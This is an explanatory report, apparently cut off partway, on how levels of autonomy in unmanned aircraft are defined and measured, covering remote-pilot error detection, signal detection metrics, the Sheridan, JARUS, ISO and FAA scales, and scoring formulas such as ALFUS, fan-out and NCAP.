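# Measuring levels of autonomy in unmanned aircraft and human detection of errors

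## Remote pilots, automation and the kinds of error a person may have to catch

An unmanned aircraft flies with no pilot on board. The class is wider than the everyday word "drone" suggests. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA chapter by Hobbs from about 2016 on the human side of the field, describes a range from insect-sized machines to the Global Hawk, a 6,700 kg jet. Nearly all of these aircraft carry some automation. Engineers and regulators rank them by how much they do without a person, and this rank or score is called a level of autonomy.

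Many of the autonomy rankings still include a person on the ground who watches the software fly the aircraft and steps in when it makes a mistake. Researchers can measure separately whether that person notices the mistake in time.

### Aircraft, control station and link

*Frequently used terms*, a glossary from ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, defines a remotely piloted aircraft system as the aircraft, the remote pilot station, the data link between them (the C2 link, for command and control) and any other components in the approved design. The remote pilot is responsible for the aircraft in flight and can intervene, even if the aircraft normally flies itself. The station may be a handheld controller for a small drone, but for a large one it looks more like an industrial control room, with banks of screens and colleagues walking in and out.

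The link carries commands to the aircraft and returns flight data and camera pictures. Hobbs estimates that a command from a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of signal processing, and the return signal adds a similar delay. The round trip can take a second or more by satellite. Even delays of under 100 milliseconds affect tasks that require continuous corrections by a person, so an aircraft that needed constant steering from the ground would be hard to fly by satellite. It also could not survive a break in the signal. Virtually every remotely piloted aircraft therefore has automation on board.

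When the control link breaks, the aircraft at first keeps following the last command it received while a timer runs. After a preset interval, perhaps a few seconds near an airport and much longer elsewhere, it starts a lost link procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a stored position. The pilot regains control when the link is restored.

Experts are still checking whether current air traffic separation distances allow for delay, according to Diotalevi's (2026) *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written for the international federation of controllers' associations. Diotalevi thinks remotely piloted aircraft may need larger distances, especially near airports.

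### What the pilot loses by staying on the ground

A pilot flying a small drone in direct sight can see what it is doing. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019), a human factors study, describes how the pilot depends on pictures from onboard cameras once the aircraft is out of sight, usually with no live sound. The camera view may be so narrow that Hobbs compares it to looking through a soda straw.

Williams (2008) examined, sense by sense, the information pilots lose by not being on board, in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He sent manufacturers a questionnaire about what their control stations show during particular failures, and compared the answers with guidance for pilots on board.

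| Event | What a pilot on board gets | What a remote pilot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Often a bang, vibration, a swing of the nose, a changed feel in the controls, engine instruments | Engine figures, often with a colour change; on some systems an alarm; perhaps a dip of the nose on camera |
| Icing | A change in engine sound, ice on visible parts, stiffer controls, power display | Power display; perhaps ice on the camera lens |
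| Stall (the wing loses lift) | Soft controls, quieter airflow, buffeting, a sense of sinking, often a stall warning | Airspeed and power figures |
| Turbulence | Motion through the whole body | Displays or a shaking camera picture |

The signals on board overlap, and Williams thinks they probably reinforce one another and speed up diagnosis. *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) reports a later simulator experiment in which sound improved responses to engine failures.

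The loss of direct sensory cues matters more in some situations than in others, though. When the onboard electrical system fails, a pilot in the cockpit also depends on displays and perhaps an alarm. In cloud, the inner ear can mislead a pilot on board about which way is up, but a remote pilot in a stationary chair mostly avoids this illusion. Even so, Hobbs cites a remote pilot who was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down.

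Display design makes some of this worse. On the control station for the Hunter, a military drone, the engine speed figure changes colour only after it leaves its limits, whereas the coloured arcs on a traditional dial also let the pilot see the needle approaching a limit. One remote pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues that crews sometimes wrote down pitch and roll numbers by hand to see which way the values were changing.

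### Automation, autonomy and supervision

Kaliardos (2022), in the FAA conference paper *Enough Fluff*, defines automating a function as building it in hardware and software instead of leaving it to a person. He uses this definition because it makes each function either automated or not. He finds "autonomous" a much worse word because people attach relative and subjective ideas to it. The useful part of the idea is how far a system can run without a person, but even that varies within one aircraft, so a single label for the whole aircraft hides the differences between functions. For example, a drone might hold its altitude unaided, need the pilot's approval before avoiding traffic, and leave the choice of an emergency landing site to the pilot.

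A pilot flying manually moves the controls and corrects each deviation, while a supervising pilot sets goals, such as waypoints and speeds, and lets computers work out how to reach them. Olson and Wuennenberg's paper from the early 2000s, *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, uses the engineer Sheridan's list of a supervisor's five jobs: planning, instructing the machine (which Sheridan calls teaching), monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. A supervisor can intervene without flying the aircraft by hand. The Global Hawk of that time had only limited manual control, so its operator often had to correct the automation by giving it new instructions.

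Remote pilots can miss errors when they are monitoring automation. Olson and Wuennenberg report that operators of automated systems look where they expect a change, typically right after they have entered a command. If the wrong behaviour is not visible then, they may have trouble finding it later. Long, quiet flights also make monitoring harder. Hobbs cites research that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among US Air Force Predator pilots.

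The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) classifies automation by task, not by aircraft. Supervised automation performs a task while a pilot monitors it, and the pilot must be able to recognise undesired performance and either mitigate it or take over. Autonomous automation leaves the pilot no means of performing the task, so it must handle every possible condition by itself. (Two further categories cover automation that only assists and automation that needs no supervision within certain conditions.) EU and UK law likewise use "autonomous operation" only for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene.

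Sakakeeny and Bulusu (2022), who study fleets in which a few pilots run many aircraft, point out that an aircraft becomes autonomous, without anyone choosing it, when it completely loses its command link. Even an attentive pilot cannot correct errors until the link is restored.

### Five kinds of automation error

An automation error is an output or action of the automation that is wrong for the situation, whether the cause is hardware, software or bad data. Who catches the error depends less on its cause than on what the pilot sees. Each kind of error below has an invented example flight, followed by a real case if there is one in the literature.

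An announced failure comes with a warning. For example, a survey drone over farmland loses satellite positioning, a tone sounds, the screen reads "position lost", and the pilot lands by hand. This should be the easiest kind of failure to catch, if the warning identifies the fault. In April 2006 a Predator B crashed after its engine lost power. Williams quotes the accident report as saying that the station sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it attributed it to a lost satellite connection.

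In a silent failure, no warning sounds, but the display still shows that something is wrong. For example, if an autopilot stops correcting for crosswind during a pipeline inspection, the map might show the aircraft 40 metres off its line and drifting. Hobbs's chapter describes a pilot who discovered a stuck throttle only after the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude it should have held. The link delay made the problem harder to recognize, because a pilot who expects late data cannot tell at once whether the aircraft has failed to level off or the display is behind.

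Misleading output looks normal and comes with no warning. If a drone's altimeter has the wrong air pressure setting, for example, the display could show a steady 500 feet while the aircraft flies at 350 feet towards a ridge. The pilot can catch the error only by comparing the display with something independent, such as the size of the trees on camera, and has no particular reason to do so. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, describe how a pilot in this position fits each new event into the mistaken picture until one event doesn't fit, by which time there may be little room left to recover.

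Hobbs describes a related case from a real flight. A crew's stored lost link procedure was valid at take-off, but nobody updated it during the flight. If the link had been lost later on, the procedure would have sent the aircraft into terrain. The link was not lost, and the error was discovered when the next crew took over.

A false warning reports a problem that does not exist. For example, a delivery drone's radar detects a flock of birds, the station displays a warning of converging traffic, and the pilot turns away and wastes battery. The greater harm comes later, when the pilot stops trusting the alarm or disables it. One aircraft in Hobbs's chapter kept turning for home during brief link outages, so its pilot set the lost link timer to just under the length of the mission. The outages were real, so this was a nuisance rather than strictly a false warning, but the new setting disabled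 the lost link procedure for almost the whole flight.

A missed warning is an alert that should have sounded and did not. For example, a glider without a transponder crosses the drone's path, and the traffic detector gives no alert. Everything else on the aircraft works, and the pilot sees the same empty traffic display as on a safe flight.

The same fault can belong to different categories on different aircraft. Ice on a wing, for example, is an announced failure if the aircraft has an ice sensor and a silent failure if it doesn't. The mix of errors a pilot faces therefore depends partly on the station's design.

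### Counting hits and misses

Signal detection theory distinguishes four outcomes when a person watches for errors. If the automation is wrong, the pilot scores a hit by intervening in time and a miss by failing to. If the automation is right, intervening is a false alarm and leaving it alone is a correct rejection, because the pilot has rightly rejected the idea that something is wrong.

In that definition, "in time" means within the error's time budget, which is the interval between the error's start and the last moment when intervention can prevent harm. A pilot who notices the error after that moment counts as having missed it.

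In an example with invented numbers, a remote pilot in a simulator reviews 1,000 automatic route changes, including 20 that the instructor has made wrong.

| | Pilot intervenes in time | Pilot does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route change is wrong | 14 hits | 6 misses | 20 |
| Route change is right | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 980 |

The detection rate is the share of errors that the pilot catches in time, here 14 / (14 + 6) = 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the pilot treats as wrong, here 49 / (49 + 931) = 5%.

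Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these two figures. This pilot judged 945 of the 1,000 changes correctly, or 94.5%, but a pilot who approved everything would have scored 98% without detecting any errors. Because errors are rare, only 14 of this pilot's 63 interventions, about 22%, were necessary.

The two rates also move together. A more suspicious pilot catches more errors and interrupts more good routes, without being any better at telling them apart. The theory separates ability from suspicion with a measure called d′ (d-prime), the detection rate minus the false alarm rate after converting each into a distance z on the standard normal curve:

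d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.524 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.17

If the same pilot, with the same d′, accepts a false alarm rate of 20%, the detection rate rises to about 91%, on the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread. The pilot then catches roughly 18 of the 20 errors but makes 196 needless interventions instead of 49. A detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate therefore doesn't show whether the pilot was skilled or just quick to intervene. The same arithmetic applies to a warning system's false and missed warnings.

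Supervised automation depends on the top row of the table. The FAA requires a pilot who can recognise undesired performance, but it also lists over-reliance as a known problem of automation. It acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour. Two aircraft could have the same level of autonomy while one pilot catches 19 errors in 20 and the other catches 5 in 20, so a level that assumes a person is watching may mean little without a measure of how many errors that person misses.

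## Scales that divide each task between person and machine

Many scales for unmanned aircraft rank automation by whether a person or a machine does each part of a task. A person does the whole task at the lowest level, a machine does it at the highest, and the levels in between divide the work in different ways. At some level the person no longer has to watch all the time. Safety below that level depends on someone noticing automation errors, while above it the machine has to detect its own errors and either deal with them or call for help.

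### Ten levels from undersea engineering

The ten-level list that later researchers have cited most widely comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control distant underwater vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. Like remote pilots, these operators dealt with poor pictures and delayed signals, and the computers of the time could take over only part of the work. The levels describe how much of a decision the person hands to the computer. The table below paraphrases the shorter version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

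| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
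| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Makes every decision and acts without regard to the person |

Suppose a drone's computer detects a storm ahead and works out a detour. At level 5 the drone stays on its route until the pilot approves the change. At level 6 the computer announces the detour and flies it unless the pilot objects within, say, 20 seconds. At level 7 the computer flies the detour and then notifies the pilot.

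The closest thing to a dividing line for monitoring falls between levels 6 and 7, although the list does not mention monitoring. Level 6 is the last at which a person can stop a wrong decision before the machine acts on it. To do so, the pilot must be at the screen, read the announcement, see what is wrong with the detour and object within the 20 seconds.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the pilot is not paying attention. If the detour leads towards a radio mast, the drone stays on its old route at level 5 but flies towards the mast at level 6. If the detour is right, level 6 is safer, because at level 5 the drone keeps heading into the storm. At level 6, a pilot who agrees with the computer and one who has fallen asleep also look the same in the flight log.

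The numbers only rank the levels, so a system at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the computer offers, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the computer has acted. Going from level 6 to 7 probably matters more for safety than going from 8 to 9.

### Four stages of a task

A single list of levels cannot describe a system that does one part of a task alone and leaves another part to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divide tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A camera system that finds and tracks other aircraft by itself but leaves every manoeuvre to the pilot is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly automated in the last two.

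They observe that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so they judge a design first by its effect on human performance, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues apply nearly the same four stages to keeping aircraft apart. First, a person or machine must collect the positions and intentions of both aircraft. The second stage is to predict whether they will come too close, how serious the conflict would be and how soon it would happen. The third is to plan a response, including which aircraft should move, and the fourth is to carry out the manoeuvre.

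This division matters for catching errors because a mistake at an early stage affects every later stage. Suppose a pilot must approve every avoiding manoeuvre, as at level 5 of the ten-level list, but only the software looks for traffic. If the software misses a glider, it predicts no conflict and proposes no manoeuvre, so the pilot has nothing to approve. The authority to approve manoeuvres doesn't help in this case unless the pilot also has an independent way to look for traffic.

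With four stages, there may be no single point at which monitoring ends, because a pilot can be out of the loop for acquiring information but fully involved in the decision. Sakakeeny and colleagues do mark a break between the third and fourth of their five levels, which are human, shared, supervisory, automated and fully automated control. Under supervisory control, the machine acts without approval but informs the person, who can intervene at any time. Under automated control, the person becomes involved only when the machine prompts them, for example because its measured performance has dropped below a set limit. Noticing that something needs correcting then depends on how well the machine measures its own performance, whereas a person under supervisory control can notice it unprompted.

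A second scale shows who has control, because a machine can be independent of one party and not of another. A drone might fly without supervision from its remote pilot while an air traffic controller still follows it and gives it instructions. An autonomy level is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose supervision it refers to.

### The JARUS levels for unmanned aircraft

The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS) is a group of experts from national aviation authorities who draft common recommendations for drone rules. Its working group on automation produced a six-level scale, which Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023) published in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*. The document also assesses what the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator must do at each level. EU Drone Port's summary, *JARUS Methodology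 for Evaluation of Automation*, illustrates the levels with airspeed control.

| Level | Division of work | Example: airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual operation | The pilot does the task without help | The pilot sets the throttle with no airspeed reading |
| 1: Assisted operation | The machine supplies information | The display shows the airspeed and its limits; the pilot sets the throttle |
| 2: Task reduction | The pilot leads and the machine does part of the work | The pilot selects an airspeed; the machine sets the throttle |
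| 3: Supervised automation | The machine does the task and the pilot monitors it continuously | The machine selects the airspeed while the pilot supervises |
| 4: Manage by exception | The machine does the task and alerts the pilot to problems | The machine selects the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it passes set limits |
| 5: Full automation | The machine does the task and the pilot normally cannot intervene | Nobody is expected to monitor or adjust the airspeed |

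Level 3 is the last level at which the pilot must monitor the machine continuously. The pilot cannot see the machine's internal states and has to judge it by its results. The pilot therefore needs enough information to recognise a bad result, and must also be able to take control. EU Drone Port notes that switching from monitoring to controlling calls for careful design of the control station.

At level 4 the pilot may do something else but must remain available and able to intervene. The summary's example is a "drone-in-a-box", a surveillance drone that works from an unattended docking station. The crew may leave such a system unsupervised once it has proved able to perform the whole function and respond to its surroundings.

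The difference between levels 3 and 4 is clearest for silent failures. For example, a drone's airspeed might swing up and down without passing its limits. A level 3 pilot might notice the swings, but a level 4 pilot gets no alert and has no duty to look. Monitoring helps less with misleading output. If ice blocks the airspeed sensor and the display keeps showing a normal figure, the level 4 pilot gets no alert, and the level 3 pilot can detect the fault only by comparing the airspeed with something else, such as engine power or satellite ground speed.

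A JARUS level is valid only within an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which an automated function is designed to work. The same function can have a different level outside these conditions. The scale applies to parts of an aircraft as well as to the whole. In a "follow-me" mode, for instance, the drone senses the person it is following, controls its flight and responds to obstacles. Each of these functions can have its own level, and the mode as a whole may have another.

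### The draft ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard whose scale also has six levels, from 0 to 5. The final draft entered the formal approval stage on 9 October 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems* (2026).

The standard's title and scope changed during drafting. ISO began the project in September 2024 as *Classification of civil unmanned aircraft system (UAS) autonomous flight control levels*, but by the May 2026 draft the English title referred to "levels of automation" of "flight control subsystems". The scope statement that ISO circulated with that draft covers the roles of human and machine "under different flight functions" and lets designers decide which functions a subsystem contains. These changes bring the standard closer to classifying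 functions instead of whole aircraft.

The public descriptions give only the ends of the scale, which are no autonomy at level 0 and full autonomy at level 5. They do not identify the level at which monitoring ends, or what the pilot must be able to do just below it. Although this scale and the JARUS scale both have six levels, monitoring may end at different levels on each.

### The FAA's four categories

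The FAA lists the JARUS scale among the sources for its 2025 framework, along with levels from the EU aviation agency EASA and the car industry. The framework uses three yes-or-no questions to sort tasks into four categories, instead of adding another set of levels.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
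| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Each category differs from the one above it in the answer to one question. Assistive automation helps with a task that it cannot do alone. Supervised automation can do the whole task, but only while a pilot monitors it. Alternative automation runs without supervision but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it doesn't. Autonomous automation does the task without a pilot to fall back on.

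A person monitors the automation at the supervised level but not at the next level, alternative. At the supervised level, the person must therefore be able to recognise when the automation is performing badly and to do the task without it. A pilot can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, someone who lands drones well by hand may not notice that an automatic landing is heading for the wrong field.

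Alternative automation removes the duty to watch the automation, but if it works only in winds below 10 metres per second, someone or something still has to notice when the wind reaches 10. The category's definition does not specify whether this is the pilot's job or the machine's. JARUS level 4 is more specific, requiring the machine to alert the pilot when an issue arises.

Alternative automation also makes it harder for pilots to maintain their skill. The FAA notes that proficiency depends on how often a pilot performs a task. With this kind of automation, the pilot may perform the task only rarely, in conditions the automation cannot handle.

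Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, and the table contains four. Most of the others would make little sense, since some of them leave nobody able to do the task. In one that can occur in practice, however, the automation does the task and the pilot has to monitor it but cannot intervene. The FAA's definition of supervised automation excludes this case by requiring that the automation enable the pilot to perform the task. A partial link failure could still cause it if the drone keeps sending its camera picture but no longer receives commands.

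The categories help determine how reliable the automation must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. They apply to information as well as control, so software that calculates the remaining fuel needs a category just as an autopilot does. If fuel calculation is a supervised task, the pilot has to be able to tell when the figure is wrong, which is difficult if the display shows only the figure.

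### One delivery flight on two scales

In an invented example, a drone carries medicine 8 kilometres from a pharmacy to a village clinic. The last two columns classify the flight's main tasks on the JARUS scale and in the FAA's categories.

| Task | Who does what | JARUS level | FAA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route following | The autopilot flies the stored route and alerts the pilot if the drone strays by more than 30 metres; the pilot can take over at any time | 4 | Alternative |
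| Obstacle avoidance | The software chooses and flies detours around cranes and trees; the pilot watches the map and camera throughout and can override it | 3 | Supervised |
| Landing | The pilot chooses a clear spot on camera and steers the descent; the software keeps the drone level and limits its speed | 2 | Assistive |

No single number describes this aircraft well. Calling it level 4, after its most automated task, suggests that the pilot can look away during the cruise, which would leave nobody watching for a crane that the software has missed. Level 2 would imply that the pilot steers all the way, though most of the flight involves no steering. The average, 3, fits obstacle avoidance but not the other two tasks, and averaging the levels is doubtful anyway because the distances between them have no defined size.

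The levels also change during the flight. If the wind exceeds what the autopilot can handle, route following is no longer at level 4 and the pilot has to steer. If the command link fails completely, route following and obstacle avoidance can continue without the pilot in the conditions they were designed for, but landing cannot. The drone's lost link procedure therefore has to include an automatic landing, for example on a prepared pad at the pharmacy, but "level 2" doesn't indicate whether it does.

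A task's label depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Landing is assistive when treated as one task. But keeping a small multi-rotor drone level during landing requires many tiny changes in motor speed every second, which the pilot cannot make by hand, so this part of the landing is autonomous. The FAA acknowledges that it may be necessary to break a large task into smaller ones before deciding what the automation and the pilot each need. A manufacturer and a regulator who divide the landing differently could therefore disagree about its category even if they agree on all the facts about the drone.

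### The case against levels

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed military studies of these levels and found them of little help to designers. The task force thought levels focused attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle could be designed to operate at one level for an entire mission. The board recommended instead that the Pentagon state explicitly which functions and responsibilities belong to the person and which to the computer, a division that could change from one phase of a mission to the next.

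This criticism is convincing for labels that cover a whole aircraft, as the delivery flight illustrates. It is weaker against the JARUS scale, which can apply to single functions. A level for one function can still be useful shorthand if it comes with the operational design domain and a description of what the pilot does.

Newman (2020) raises a different objection in *Coming to Terms*. He argues that autonomy has no degrees because a task is either supervised by someone or not. He accepts "levels of automation", with autonomy as the highest, but not "levels of autonomy", as in the ALFUS scale for unmanned systems. He also argues that autonomy doesn't depend on task complexity, so even a simple machine like a modern elevator is autonomous if nobody supervises it.

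Under Newman's test, a task is supervised if a pilot is watching and is able and willing to intervene when necessary. If the pilot watches but cannot act, the pilot is only observing, and the operation is autonomous. It is also autonomous if the pilot could act but isn't watching. Newman writes that "the developer creates automation, and the user grants autonomy."

Under Newman's test, the same drone can change from supervised to autonomous when its pilot looks away. This makes the test awkward for a regulator, who has to approve a design before anyone flies it and cannot know where each pilot will be looking. But the test takes account of whether the pilot is actually supervising, which the scales leave out. JARUS level 3 and the FAA's supervised category specify only what the pilot is supposed to do.

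The weak point in his argument is the sharp line between watching and not watching. Suppose a pilot looks at the display every 30 seconds and recognises any error immediately. If an error leaves 60 seconds to intervene, the pilot will always see it in time. If it leaves only 10 seconds and can start at any moment, the pilot will see about one in three in time. The same behaviour is adequate supervision only in the first case. Whether a task is supervised well enough is therefore partly a matter of degree, even if "autonomous" is a yes-or-no word.

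The critics also disagree with each other about the word "autonomous". The Defense Science Board held that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level, while Newman calls "supervised autonomy" an oxymoron. AIAA's *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American aerospace engineers' society, defines an autonomous system as one that pursues goals within delegated limits, either independently or "with limited external control or direct human intervention". By this definition, a drone could be autonomous even if its pilot occasionally corrects it, but under the FAA's definition the tasks the pilot corrects would not be autonomous. It is therefore hard to tell from a manufacturer's claim that an aircraft is autonomous whether anyone has to watch it.

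### Attaching categories to tasks

The usual reply to these criticisms is to classify individual tasks instead of giving the whole aircraft a number. The FAA takes this approach, and Newman agrees that people should judge trust task by task. He thinks that a drone might earn enough trust to fly a simple trip in good weather without supervision but still need supervision for harder tasks or in bad weather. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) likewise defines a level of automation as the balance of human and computer control over a given task. It adds that levels designed for other kinds of transport, such as cars, do not transfer directly to ships.

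Task categories avoid the false average in the delivery example and make it possible to identify which automation errors a person is supposed to catch. They are clearly better than one number for the aircraft, but they do not show how well the person will catch those errors. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that a model of levels and stages can predict this. In a reply to Kaber, another human factors researcher, they agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers face in real operations.

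Classifying each task separately also doesn't show how much one pilot has to monitor in total. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe one pilot running four aircraft around Dallas and central Texas. One has just taken off, one is approaching busy airspace, one is taxiing, and one is joining the traffic at a small airport without a control tower. The aircraft may use four different types of command link, and the pilot may have to talk to several controllers while listening to the small airport's radio frequency. If each aircraft has three supervised tasks, the pilot has twelve to monitor, but each task is still in the same category as it would be with one aircraft.

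## Formulas and tests that score an aircraft's autonomy

A task category identifies who is supposed to watch the automation, but it cannot show which of two drones is more autonomous if both fly supervised inspections. Engineers have therefore tried to score autonomy numerically. Some check which capabilities a vehicle has, some measure how long a person spends helping it, and others test its parts before it flies. The safety of supervised automation depends on its supervisor, but none of the measures below includes a term for errors that the supervisor misses. Some measures produce a better score when the pilot misses an error than when the pilot catches it.

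### Autonomous Control Levels

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed the Autonomous Control Levels (ACL) in 2002. He distinguished autonomy from intelligence, giving bacteria as an example of something autonomous but not intelligent. He cared about how well an unmanned aircraft does its tasks without moment-to-moment oversight from an operator. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) summarises his chart as a scale from 0 to 9 on which each level adds capabilities to the one below.

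| Level | What the aircraft can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing alone: a person flies it by radio control |
| 1 | Fly a mission planned in advance |
| 2 | Switch between stored mission plans as the situation changes |
| 3 to 5 | Deal with its own faults and with unexpected events |
| 6 to 9 | Coordinate and cooperate with other aircraft, up to full autonomy at 9 |

The evaluator lists an aircraft's capabilities and finds the highest level on the chart that matches them. The chart has separate columns for perception, decision-making and cooperation, so the evaluator can give three scores instead of one. A lone inspection drone cannot properly reach the top levels, however well it flies, because those levels describe groups of aircraft.

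Levels 3 to 5 come closest to covering missed errors, because an aircraft that handles its own faults leaves fewer for the pilot to find. But the level shows only that the aircraft can handle faults, not how many it detects or how many of the rest the pilot would notice.

### The three axes of ALFUS

The framework in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) considers a system's independence from people, the difficulty of its mission and the difficulty of its surroundings. Independence alone is not enough, because a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. A working group developed the framework over 17 workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

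| Axis | Some of its metrics |
|---|---|
| Human independence | Share of mission time in which a person intervenes; how much of the plan a person made in advance; whether the person assigns whole missions or steers; the person's workload |
| Mission complexity | Number of subtasks and decisions; collaboration with other vehicles; ability to replan during the mission |
| Environmental complexity | Share of possible moves that are acceptable; how fast the surroundings change; how many features the vehicle recognises |

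Each axis score is normally a weighted average of its metrics. With metric scores m and weights w that add up to 1:

axis score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

One environmental metric, the solution ratio, is the number of moves the vehicle could make divided by the number that would meet the mission's objectives. Over an open field, a drone can safely take any of 12 headings, so the ratio is 12/12 = 1. Between two cranes, only 2 of the 12 might be safe, and the ratio rises to 6. If no heading is safe, the ratio is infinite. The ratio does not measure how tight a gap is, so Huang and colleagues add a separate difficulty rating.

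Exyn Technologies' *The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, a 2024 proposal for a role-based scale of drone autonomy, gives another reason to score the surroundings. A robot can seem highly autonomous in a place that happens to suit its sensors.

An average score can hide a weakness that limits a drone's other abilities. A drone that scores 2 for perception and 8 for tactical behaviour averages 5, but it cannot carry out complex behaviour in surroundings it does not perceive. Huang and colleagues recommend using the lower score in such cases. They also think merging the three axes into one index would probably oversimplify.

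ALFUS is more a plan for a measure than a finished measure. The 2007 version leaves several scales "to be defined". roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels*, a course page on autonomous vehicles, adds that ALFUS has no agreed way to divide missions into tasks and no standard scoring scales, so competing companies could score the same robot differently.

The framework accounts for supervision mainly through the human independence axis, but the intervention metric there is seriously flawed because a pilot who misses an error spends no time correcting it. The share of intervention time therefore stays low, and the vehicle appears more independent than it would with a pilot who caught the error. Huang and colleagues suggest that a later version might split interaction time into parts such as monitoring and moving the controls. If monitoring counts toward the share, a pilot who watches for the whole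 flight has a share of 100%, whether or not they notice any errors.

The same flaw is easier to calculate in a formula that Meakin published in 2021, which Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, lists among earlier measures. Its core is the share of changes in the environment that pass without the supervisor interacting:

(changes in the environment − supervisor interactions) / changes in the environment

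Suppose a drone encounters 50 changes in its surroundings, such as gusts and moving vehicles, and responds wrongly to 10 of them. If the pilot corrects all 10 errors, the autonomy score is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.80. If the pilot corrects only 4, the score rises to (50 − 4) / 50 = 0.92. The drone performs the same in both cases, but the second score is higher because the pilot left six errors uncorrected.

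### Neglect time and fan-out

Huang and colleagues mention that evaluators could also describe human independence by "neglect tolerance", or how well a vehicle copes without attention. One way to express it is neglect time, meaning how long a pilot can leave the vehicle alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the pilot then needs to put things right. Together they give an estimate of fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can run:

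fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each drone can fly alone for 4.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is (4.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 10. The pilot attends to the ten drones in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. This is an upper limit because it allows no time for switching between drones and assumes that two never need help at once.

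It also assumes that the pilot notices any error on every visit. Suppose the pilot looks at a drifting drone for 30 seconds, doesn't notice the drift and moves on. The drone has already flown for 4.5 minutes since the last visit and will fly for another 4.5 before the next, so it goes 9.5 minutes without effective attention. If an error with a time budget of six minutes started just after the last effective visit, the drone would survive only if the pilot caught the error on the first visit.

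The effect of a missed error depends on how evaluators measure neglect time. If they track the drone's distance from its route, they see the drift begin after 4.5 minutes whether or not the pilot notices it. But if they measure the gaps between the pilot's corrections, a pilot who misses every other drift produces gaps of 9.5 minutes. The formula then gives a fan-out of (9.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 20, so an operator could conclude that this pilot can run twice as many drones.

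### Scoring a system before anyone uses it

The Non-Contextual Autonomy Potential (NCAP) predicts how autonomously a system could operate, using tests of the system and its components during development. "Non-contextual" means that the score leaves out the mission and the surroundings, so unlike an intervention ratio, it doesn't require a mission with a person in it. Durst, Gray and Trentini developed NCAP for unmanned ground vehicles in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) and presented it for unmanned systems generally in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (2013).

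Hertel, Donald and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, applied NCAP to seven small drones. They first gave each drone an autonomy level based on which of four layers it has: perception, modelling, planning and execution. A drone whose cameras only send pictures to a pilot is at level 0. A level 1 drone builds a model from its sensor data, for instance by recognising an object. A level 2 drone can also plan routes but needs a person to choose one. A level 3 drone carries out the plan without help.

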